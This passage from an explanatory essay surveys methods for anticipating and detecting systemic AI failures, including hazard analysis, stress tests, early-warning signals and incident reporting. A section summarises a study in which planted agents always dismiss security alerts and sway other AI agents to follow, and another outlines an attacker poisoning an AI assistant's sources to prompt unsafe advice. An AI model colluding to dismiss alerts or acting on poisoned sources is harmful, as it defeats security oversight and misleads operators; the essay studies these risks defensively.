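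Each scenario leads to a requirement. The agency could stop the 14-day clock when a letter comes back, require notice before model updates, and have someone phone the recipient before suspending a payment. If calls reached three quarters of the 800 people who never saw their letters, 200 would still lose payments.

The analyst can also draw a larger diagram covering several institutions. If ten agencies use the same provider, each sees only its own suspensions, and the diagram would show that nobody receives feedback from all ten. A regulator could collect that feedback. STPA is less suited to institutions that influence one another without anyone in charge, such as banks that copy each other's fraud warnings. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out social influence and shared decisions.

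### What STPA found in AI systems, and what it cost

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems. They drew nine control diagrams in all.

| System | How the researchers gathered information |
|---|---|
| Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies | One preliminary meeting with its developers and a published paper |
| Canadian learning system that adjusts insulin doses | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
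| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

The researchers often found that feedback between teams was missing. For example, developers trained models on data that another group had collected earlier, and had no way to learn about its faults from that group. Users also misunderstood what a system could do. Another group of scenarios, which the researchers consider specific to AI, arose when retraining or wider use changed a system faster than its safeguards changed.

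Such an analysis can produce demanding constraints. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applied STPA to advanced AI, includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. To meet it, the benefits agency would have to review its checks before every significant update rather than once a year.

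These studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems, but they are weaker evidence that it works better than other methods. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, the lead author did each analysis and then compared the hazards with published research and experts' views, but no second team analysed the same systems with a fault tree or FMEA. The researchers also warn that an analyst's values affect the result, and suggest having different analysts compare their lists of hazards.

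The best figures on the effort and benefit of hazard analysis come from ordinary software. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to analyse the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that estimate is right, the return was good, since one serious outage can cost more than two engineers' salaries. But the engineers made the estimate in hindsight, when it is easier to recognise which defects mattered.

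### Estimating probabilities without a failure record

STPA does not show which scenarios are most likely. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the likelihood of each chain of events with the severity of its outcome. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance that a reactor core will be damaged. It normally relies on failure records for parts such as pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI model cannot be divided into such parts, and that its behaviour may change with each update.

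Their version therefore starts from four aspects of a system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it affects. Assessors go through these aspects and sample hazards from each, because nobody could list every possible harm. They use three kinds of question:

- What if one aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same? If the agency let the AI suspend payments without a caseworker, the fault tree would predict 1,550 wrongly suspended people a month instead of 350.
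- Could the system do harm by succeeding as well as by failing? An AI that found every trivial mismatch in the records could lead the agency to suspend thousands of people over spelling mistakes.
- Could two aspects be dangerous together? Access to bank details may be harmless until the system can also send messages to claimants.

Assessors then trace a pathway from each hazard to its effects on society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, which closely matches the problem of shared models, biased diagnoses build up in one healthcare system, spread as other providers adopt similar models, and become entrenched as medical practice adapts to them.

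Assessors choose broad probability bands rather than exact figures, and record their evidence and assumptions. For the agency, they might estimate a 1 to 10 per cent chance each year that the provider releases a seriously faulty update. If it does, they might estimate a 10 to 100 per cent chance that staff miss the fault for a month, and the same range for the chance that the resulting suspensions cause many evictions. Multiplying the three lowest figures together, and then the three highest, gives a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 each year that all three events happen.

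A range that wide cannot support a precise spending decision, but it can help the agency compare pathways and see which estimate most needs better evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors could check their bands against later events. If they put 200 separate pathways in the band of 1 to 10 per cent a year, between 2 and 20 should occur in a typical year. An agency with only five such pathways would learn little from one year, because if each had a 5 per cent chance, there would be a 77 per cent chance that none occurred that year. A regulator could pool assessments from many agencies, provided they defined the events the same way.

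### Simulating the agency

Modellers can use simulation to study effects that build up over time. In system dynamics, they track totals, such as the number of appeals waiting, and the rates at which these totals rise and fall.

Suppose the agency receives 450 appeals a week and can handle 500. People who are waiting telephone to ask about their cases, and every 1,000 waiting appeals take up enough staff time to reduce capacity by 50 a week. If B is the number waiting, in thousands, the weekly change in the number of appeals is

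450 − (500 − 50B) = 50B − 50

A backlog of 800 appeals shrinks by 10 in the first week, but a backlog of 1,200 grows by 10, and the growth speeds up. A faulty update that produced 1,200 extra appeals in one week could therefore start a backlog that keeps growing after the provider fixes the fault. The agency would need temporary staff to bring the backlog below 1,000.

The model's inputs are the starting totals, the rates and the strength of each feedback. To check the model, the agency could measure how many calls people make while they wait, then see whether the model reproduces an earlier surge in appeals that the modeller did not use to set the rates.

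In an agent-based simulation, the modeller gives rules to individual claimants, caseworkers and institutions and lets them interact. The agents are these simulated people and organisations, not necessarily AI agents. Because the simulation tracks individuals, it can show who bears the harm. If 800 people lose a payment each month, the 9,600 payments lost in a year could affect 9,600 people once each or the same 800 people twelve times. A model that tracks only totals would treat the two cases alike, although the second is much more likely to lead to evictions.

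Agent-based simulations need more data, including how often people move and how caseworkers respond to pressure. They are also harder to check because several sets of rules can produce the same total. A modeller should therefore compare the simulation with details it was not built to match, such as how many people the agency suspended twice. A small trial with real caseworkers would be a stronger test.

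Written scenarios can help modellers decide what to simulate. Darius and colleagues describe a pattern in social welfare that they call implicit social scoring, and they developed Agentology, a graphical language for drawing how AI systems interact. Scenarios can reveal an overlooked possibility, but not how often it would occur.

### Stress tests with a failing AI supplier

In a bank stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and each bank calculates how much it would lose. Suppose a bank has £12 billion of capital against £100 billion of loans, adjusted for risk. If it would lose £5 billion, its capital would fall from 12 to about 7 per cent of those loans, and the supervisor compares this with the required minimum. In 2009, US supervisors tested 19 large banks and told 10 of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

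A stress test can miss risks that its scenario leaves out. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 but needed a rescue that October, after its holdings of government debt lost value and lenders stopped financing it.

For AI, the scenario could be the failure of one supplier at many institutions. The organisers would have to specify at least the following:

- whether the service stops or keeps running and gives wrong answers
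- when the failure begins, how long it lasts and which institutions depend on the supplier, including through other companies
- how much work staff can do by hand
- whether backup suppliers have room for everyone and use different models and data centres
- how institutions' responses affect one another
- how much disruption the public can tolerate, which UK financial regulators call an impact tolerance.

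Suppose ten benefits agencies each process 10,000 claims a day with AI but could process only 3,000 by hand. After a five-day outage, each has a backlog of 35,000. Each plans to hire temporary staff who can process another 2,000 claims a day, which would clear the backlog in 17.5 working days. If the limit is 20 days, every agency passes when it tests its plan alone. But if all ten rely on the same staffing company, which can supply only four of them, the other six have no spare capacity to clear their backlogs. The organisers would discover this only by testing the agencies together.

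Wrong answers need a different measure, because staff may not know that anything has happened. If a fault wrongly suspends payments to 800 people a day, and staff take ten days to notice it and two more to stop it, then 9,600 people lose payments. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, include the time from detection to containment among their five criteria for judging whether a system is ready for use. In this example, halving the two days from detection to containment would spare 800 people, while halving the ten days before detection would spare 4,000.

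Thapa and colleagues also outline a scenario that organisers could adapt. In it, an electricity company uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe action. An operator under time pressure accepts the recommendation, and other software reuses the false information. A test based on this scenario would need to measure what the operator does as well as whether the assistant gives a wrong answer.

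Recent tests of banks have covered parts of the problem. In 2024, the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that damaged the databases of their core systems, and required 28 of them to test their recovery. The European Banking Authority's 2025 stress test applied an economic scenario in which 64 banks would have lost a combined €547 billion. Neither test was about an AI supplier. The central banks' 2026 simulations of AI investors concern herding, not the loss of a shared service.

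### Evidence that the methods prevent failures

Fault trees and FMEA have the longest record. Aircraft makers and nuclear engineers have used them for decades. Both industries have become much safer, but they also improved training, inspections and materials over the same period, so it is unclear how many accidents these methods prevented.

Experience in nuclear power provides some evidence for probabilistic risk assessment. A 1975 US study of reactor safety concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was consistent with that conclusion, but reviewers had found in 1978 that the study understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. This suggests that such assessments are more reliable for identifying how accidents could happen than for estimating how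 likely they are. Because this evidence comes from physical equipment, it offers limited support for the version adapted to AI.

The most direct comparison of STPA with other methods comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, which asked specialists to analyse a nuclear plant's design using different methods. By Leveson's account, only those using STPA found the cause of a real incident at the plant, which the organisers had kept secret. The test was fair in that the analysts did not know the answer, but it covered only one system, and Leveson developed STPA.

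Stress tests have led banks to raise capital, a measurable change, but supervisors can't show how many banks would have failed without the tests. Simulations of institutions that use AI are still mostly worked examples, as are the STPA studies of AI by Rismani and colleagues. An agency could gather evidence on how well such methods work by having separate teams apply two methods to the same system before launch. It could then count how many later incidents each team had predicted, and how many of their warnings had led to a useful change.

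### Whether harms can be listed in advance

Laws such as the EU's AI Act also depend on identifying hazards in advance, because they impose stricter duties on uses that lawmakers consider dangerous. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this approach assumes that regulators can list harms in advance, that causes work in stable ways, and that a rule does not change the system it governs.

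The third assumption leads Paz to imagine a firm that replaces one high-risk decision system with several smaller tools and a human reviewer. Each part falls below the legal threshold, and auditors who examine the parts separately miss discrimination that arises from their combination. Small firms leave the market because they cannot afford the paperwork, so customers depend more on the large firms that remain.

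The benefits agency could produce the same result. Suppose it uses three tools in sequence, and each is 1.2 times as likely to forward a claim from a minority group as a claim from anyone else. If auditors accept any ratio up to 1.25, each tool passes its audit. But claims from the minority group are 1.2³, or about 1.7, times as likely to be forwarded by all three.

Paz says that real regulators have seen this pattern repeatedly, but cites no case of it. The AI Act would also make the trick difficult for this agency. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps public authorities decide whether to grant or withdraw essential benefits. It exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, which might cover software that formats letters, but the exemption does not apply to tools that profile people, such as one that scores claimants.

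Rules based on an incomplete list of hazards still remove some of them. Suppose an agency wrongly suspends payments to 1,000 people a month, 600 of them for reasons on the regulator's list. If the rules prevent half of those 600 cases, 300 people keep their payments. If the agency's response to the rules causes 100 new wrongful suspensions, there are still 200 fewer in total. The rules would fail only if they caused at least as much harm as they prevented, which would have to be measured. Paz concedes that risk-based rules can be useful in limited contexts, but calls them structurally incapable of managing emergent harm.

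Paz proposes that regulators treat rules as provisional and test them with agent-based and system-dynamics simulations. This would help regulators anticipate how firms might respond, but someone would still have to imagine the harms in advance. For example, a simulated agency can split its AI into smaller tools only if the modeller has included that option. Paz values simulation for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction, which also makes it harder to tell when a simulation is wrong.

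Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every harm, but they still sample hazards systematically, and the sample can grow as new failures are found. A regulator can keep its list of known hazards and also adopt the best part of Paz's proposal, which is to measure outcomes for the whole process, such as how many eligible people lose their payments and which groups they belong to. For the agency with three tools, the regulator would then find the ratio of 1.7 even though every tool had passed its audit.

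## Watching for warning signs in operation

No list of hazards is complete, so institutions also have to watch their AI once it is in use. They can look for statistical signs that a system is becoming less stable, track conditions that make joint failures more likely, such as reliance on one supplier, and collect reports of errors that staff caught in time. But any warning can be false, and acting on it costs money.

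### Slower recovery near a tipping point

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes a tipping point as a point where a small change can have a large, abrupt effect that sustains itself and is hard to reverse. As a system slowly approaches such a point, it often takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

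Suppose a hospital counts its waiting patients every morning, and x is the difference from the usual number. A simple model is

x(t + 1) = f × x(t) + noise

Here f is the share of today's difference that remains tomorrow, and the noise is each day's random variation. If f is 0.5, half of a sudden backlog is gone after a day. As the hospital loses spare staff, f rises, and when it reaches 1 the backlog no longer shrinks.

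The variance V of x satisfies V = f²V + the variance of the noise, so V is the variance of the noise divided by (1 − f²).

| f | Days until half of a backlog is gone | Variance, as a multiple of the noise's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The correlation between one day's value and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals f. An analyst can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation without knowing why the hospital is becoming less stable. Checking both is safer because variance also rises when the daily disturbances get larger, even if f stays the same.

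### Where the signal works and where it fails

The signal has worked best in experiments. In 2010, John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually reduced the food given to water-flea populations and detected warning signs about eight generations before the tipping point. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues found that yeast populations recovered more slowly the closer they were to collapse. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added predatory fish to a lake, compared it with a similar lake nearby, and saw warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

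In all three experiments, the researchers changed conditions gradually and took frequent measurements. The most similar AI service is one that slowly loses spare capacity. If a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80, it clears a backlog of 100 requests in 5 seconds. If it receives 95, it takes 20 seconds. Engineers could measure this slowdown in recovery long before the service fails.

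A sudden shock gives no such warning. The update at the forty hospitals took effect all at once, so Monday's data could not have shown a slower recovery. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviewed research showing that some systems shift abruptly without recovering more slowly first, while in others recovery slows but no shift follows.

Even a gradual change can be hard to detect. If the hospital compares 30 daily counts from before a change with 30 from after it, chance typically moves the estimate of f by about 0.2, as much as a real rise from 0.5 to 0.7. With a year of daily counts on each side, chance typically moves the estimate by 0.06. But a provider may update its model several times in a year, so the analyst would be comparing different systems.

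*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the signal on ten honeybee hives. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. The paper scored how well each indicator separated the two groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning no better than guessing.

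| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Healthy colonies often showed the same trends as those that collapsed. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but simulations by Proverbio and colleagues also suggest that the method needs more data than beekeepers have. A year of simulated data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, no matter how often the researchers sampled it. In a 27-year series, the signal took more than four years to appear. The simplest indicator, the average, did best in the real hives, so an institution should probably chart its AI's error rate before trying anything more elaborate.

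### How past collapses flatter the signal

Researchers often test warning signals on historical collapses, which can make the signals look better than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions, so no tipping point was approaching. They picked out 266 populations that had collapsed by chance. Many of these showed a much stronger rise in variance or autocorrelation before the collapse than populations chosen regardless of whether they collapsed.

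This happens because a stable population can collapse by chance only through a quick run of bad luck, and such a run looks like slow recovery. A researcher who studied only the collapses would conclude that the signal had predicted them. The title refers to a courtroom mistake in which a prosecutor confuses the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a defendant who matches it is innocent.

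Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with several populations avoid the bias of studying only those that collapsed, because researchers can also follow the ones that survive. For the same reason, an analyst testing a warning signal on banks that failed also needs the records of similar banks that survived.

### Tests on AI agents

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports what appears to be the only direct test of these signals on AI agents so far, and that test was exploratory. The agents worked in groups, usually of twelve, and decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. In many runs, the researchers planted agents that always chose to dismiss. They counted a group as captured when at least three quarters of its other agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row.

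Magistrali and Shani looked back over 84 runs, 18 of which ended in capture, and scored the indicators on the scale used for the beehives. Variance and autocorrelation both scored 0.58, barely better than guessing. When they set the variance alarm to sound in at most 10 per cent of the periods with no capture ahead, it gave advance warning of only 1 of the 18 captures.

This was a hard test for the signal. Each measurement covered only six rounds, and the planted agents arrived suddenly. The researchers' model of the groups has no tipping point, so the theory gives little reason to expect slowing down. Some of the 18 captures were also harmless, because the agents had agreed to dismiss alerts that had an innocent explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence about slow decline, but it gives institutions no reason to rely on the signal. Nobody appears to have tested the signal on institutions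 that use AI.

*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that fluctuations peak when a language model's accuracy on a problem jumps during training. This finding is about learning rather than failure. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is always highest at 50 per cent accuracy, so a peak halfway through the jump does not give advance warning of it.

Newer methods learn the warning pattern from examples. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) reports that one such method gave earlier and more accurate warnings than variance and autocorrelation did on 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology. An institution would still need examples that resemble its own failures, and few such examples are on record.

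Developers have had more success predicting when a single agent will fail at a task. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity predicts failure earlier than the agent's behaviour does. However, a hospital that rents a model usually cannot see that activity.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that high scores for such predictors can also mislead. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it fails 10 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones. A predictor that only distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones would score 0.81, but a hospital could not use it to tell whether the agent's current attempt at a task was going wrong.

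### Measuring dependence and errors directly

A regulator can measure the conditions that make joint failures likely without waiting for a system to slow down, although the data are scattered.

| Indicator | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Map of dependence on suppliers | Contracts, subcontractors and model versions | Each institution knows its direct suppliers, and they know theirs |
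| Concentration index | Each supplier's share of users or cases at every layer | Mostly suppliers |
| Test of whether models err alike | Several models' answers to the same cases, and the correct answers | Anyone with access can collect answers, but institutions often hold the outcomes |
| Count of near misses | Errors caught before they did harm, and the number of cases checked | Staff, if anyone records them |

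Finance has made the most progress on mapping its dependence on technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and important subcontractors. In November 2025, EU supervisors used these registers to designate 19 technology companies as critical suppliers. But the registers record contracts and services, not which version of a model is in use, so they could not show that an update was about to reach every bank on the same night. Hospitals and benefits agencies have no equivalent EU-wide register.

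A concentration index depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different supplier. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index by hospital is 0.1, which suggests little concentration. If one hospital treats 55 per cent of the region's patients and the others treat 5 per cent each, the index by patient is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05², or about 0.33. Neither figure shows how quickly a hospital could change supplier, so a regulator would need to ask about that separately.

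Testing whether models make the same errors requires giving every model the same cases and repeating the test after each update. One answer per case may not be enough, because a model's answers to the same case can vary. Tieman and Markou collected five answers to each question from every model. Institutions could pool past cases with known outcomes into a confidential test set, which would show shared errors in their own work better than a public test would.

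Near misses are more common than harm, so a change in their number is easier to distinguish from chance. In the benefits agency's original fault tree, the AI wrongly flags about 1,250 eligible claims a week. Caseworkers catch 1,000 of these, and about 75 people lose a payment because of the rest. If an update raises wrong flags by a fifth, the number caught rises to 1,200, a far larger increase than chance would explain, while the number of people who lose a payment rises to 90, which could easily be chance.

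However, near misses can also fall because reviewers are missing more errors. If caseworkers become less careful and catch only 60 per cent of wrong flags, the weekly count of near misses drops from 1,000 to 750, while the number of people who lose payments doubles to 150. A manager who looked only at the count would think the AI had improved. The agency could detect the problem by adding a few test cases with known errors and measuring how many of them caseworkers catch.

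An institution could estimate how many errors go unnoticed by having two people check the same files separately. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20/10 = 60. Together they found 40, so about 20 remain. This assumes that the errors one checker misses are independent of those the other misses. If both tend to overlook the same difficult cases, the true number is higher.

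### Incident reports in Europe and at the OECD

Near misses at one institution can warn others only if someone passes them on. As Kolt and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act includes duties to monitor high-risk systems and report incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to tell national authorities about a serious incident, meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

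- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a serious incident once it has established that the AI caused or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An institution that identifies such an incident must inform the provider first, then the authorities.

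Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The main rules for these start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as decisions on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, so Article 73's reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Under a separate duty, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. The European Commission gained powers to enforce this a year later.

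These rules would catch a clear, serious failure more easily than a small fault spread across many institutions, because each institution may see no reason to blame the AI. Errors that staff catch in time do not count as serious incidents, because no harm follows.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, instead gathers news reports through its AI incident monitor. Software sorts them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The monitor also covers countries outside the EU and does not depend on companies to report themselves. But journalists rarely hear about errors that staff caught, and increased news coverage can be mistaken for an increase in failures.

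Automated classification can also present disputed facts as settled. The OECD monitor's entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* attributes the outages to AI-assisted changes and poor review of AI-written code, which Amazon disputes. The page labels its summary and the reasons for its classification as AI-generated, and carries a disclaimer that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Researchers can use such entries to find cases, but they should check the causes in other sources before counting the cases.

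### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and warns the industry about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

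| | EU AI Act | OECD monitor | US aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Providers and institutions, by law | Journalists | Staff, voluntarily |
| Does it cover near misses? | No | Only those in the news | Yes |
| Main weakness | Someone must first suspect the AI | Counts depend on news coverage | Counts do not show how common a problem is |

An AI version would let a nurse report a strange score without accusing her employer or its supplier. The body that received the reports could then notice if nurses at six hospitals described the same problem. But it would need to know which model each hospital used, and a nurse may not know that. Removing the supplier's name to protect the hospital would also remove the information that connected the reports, so the body could keep suppliers' names in its private records and publish only the pattern.

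Such a reporting system would not show whether AI was becoming safer. Reports might double because errors doubled or because more staff had heard of the system. Some errors might also go unreported because staff didn't notice them. A pilot usually knows when an aircraft has come too close to the ground, but a nurse may never learn that a plausible score was wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

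Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when failures are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of weeks precede a failure, and an alarm sounds in 90 per cent of those weeks and 5 per cent of the others. Over 10,000 weeks:

- 100 weeks precede a failure, and the alarm sounds in 90 of them
- 9,900 weeks do not, and the alarm sounds in 495 of them
- the share of true alarms is 90/(90 + 495), or about 15 per cent.

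An institution that acts on every alarm therefore benefits about 15 per cent of the time. If acting on a true alarm would avert a loss of £10 million, this policy saves money only if each response costs less than about £1.5 million. If acting would prevent only half of the loss, the limit is about £770,000. Staff would hear about three alarms a year, but only about one every two years would be true, so they might learn to ignore alarms.

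Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few failures. If the alarm caught 99 per cent of failures instead of 90, the share of alarms that were true would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. If instead it sounded falsely in 1 per cent of weeks rather than 5, the share would rise to 48 per cent.

The alarm in this example is also better than many real ones. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) reports a simulation in which an alarm based on variance, set to catch 90 per cent of transitions, had a false-alarm rate of 49 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be true if failures were as rare as in the example.

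A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the agency reruns a set of test cases after each alarm, and this check is as accurate as the alarm and independent of it. When both indicate a problem, they are right 77 per cent of the time. If the check repeats half of the alarm's false warnings, perhaps because both rely on the same model, they are right only 25 per cent of the time.

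Pooling alarms from many institutions is even more powerful. If forty hospitals each have the original alarm and their false alarms are independent, at least one will sound falsely in 87 per cent of weeks, but eight or more will sound falsely together in only 0.07 per cent. A fault in their shared model would almost always set off at least eight. If such a fault were present in 1 per cent of weeks, about 93 per cent of these joint alarms would be true. Pooling would help less if the hospitals all bought the same monitoring software, because their false alarms would then tend to coincide.

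### Acting early on incomplete evidence

Kolt and colleagues make three proposals for governments that have to act on such uncertain signs.

Kolt and colleagues propose that regulators act early and at scale. To act early, regulators should have the staff and powers to step in before a harm has fully developed. Kolt and colleagues compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, while information is still incomplete. To act at scale, regulators must be able to reach every institution that uses a faulty tool. Manual checks may be too slow for this, so Kolt and colleagues accept that automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks.

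Kolt and colleagues also want adaptive rules, which regulators revise as they learn. The AI Act lets officials update some provisions without rewriting the whole law, but does not specify what evidence should prompt a change. They think this lack of detail can be an advantage, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every case, but it also leaves companies less certain about what the law will require. Rules that are easy to change are also easier to remove, as when President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025.

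The last proposal is to set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for a precise estimate of the risk. This draws on the precautionary principle, under which people who want to do something risky may first have to show that it is safe.

Critics object that precaution fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. For example, a hospital that switches off a useful AI system after a false alarm may harm patients the AI would have helped. Kolt and colleagues reply that when a failure can spread quickly, delay multiplies the harm, while the losses from acting early often only add up.

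How a regulator should respond to a warning sign depends on how fast the failure spreads. Suppose a fault has reached ten institutions and costs each of them £1 million, and the regulator can stop it now or wait three weeks for better evidence. If the number of affected institutions doubles every week, waiting adds 70 institutions and £70 million in losses. With a 15 per cent chance that the alarm is true, acting now is worthwhile if it costs less than about £10.5 million. If the fault instead reaches five more institutions in the first week and the number of new cases halves each week after that, waiting adds only about nine institutions, and the limit falls to about £1.3 million. A £5 million shutdown is therefore worthwhile only in the first case, and early in a failure the regulator may not know which case it faces.

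The harm from acting early can also multiply. If a regulator had ordered all forty hospitals to switch off their ranking software at once because of a false alarm, the order could have started a cascade like Wednesday's. Kolt and colleagues claim only that precaution can pass a cost-benefit test in certain cases, and they leave the study of particular settings to later work.

A regulator can limit the harm from a mistake by starting with small, easily reversed steps. It could ask the provider to pause an update at half the hospitals, chosen at random, while engineers investigate. This would reduce the damage from a real fault without giving up most of the update's benefit if the alarm is false. Engineers could also compare the two groups of hospitals to see whether the alarm was right.
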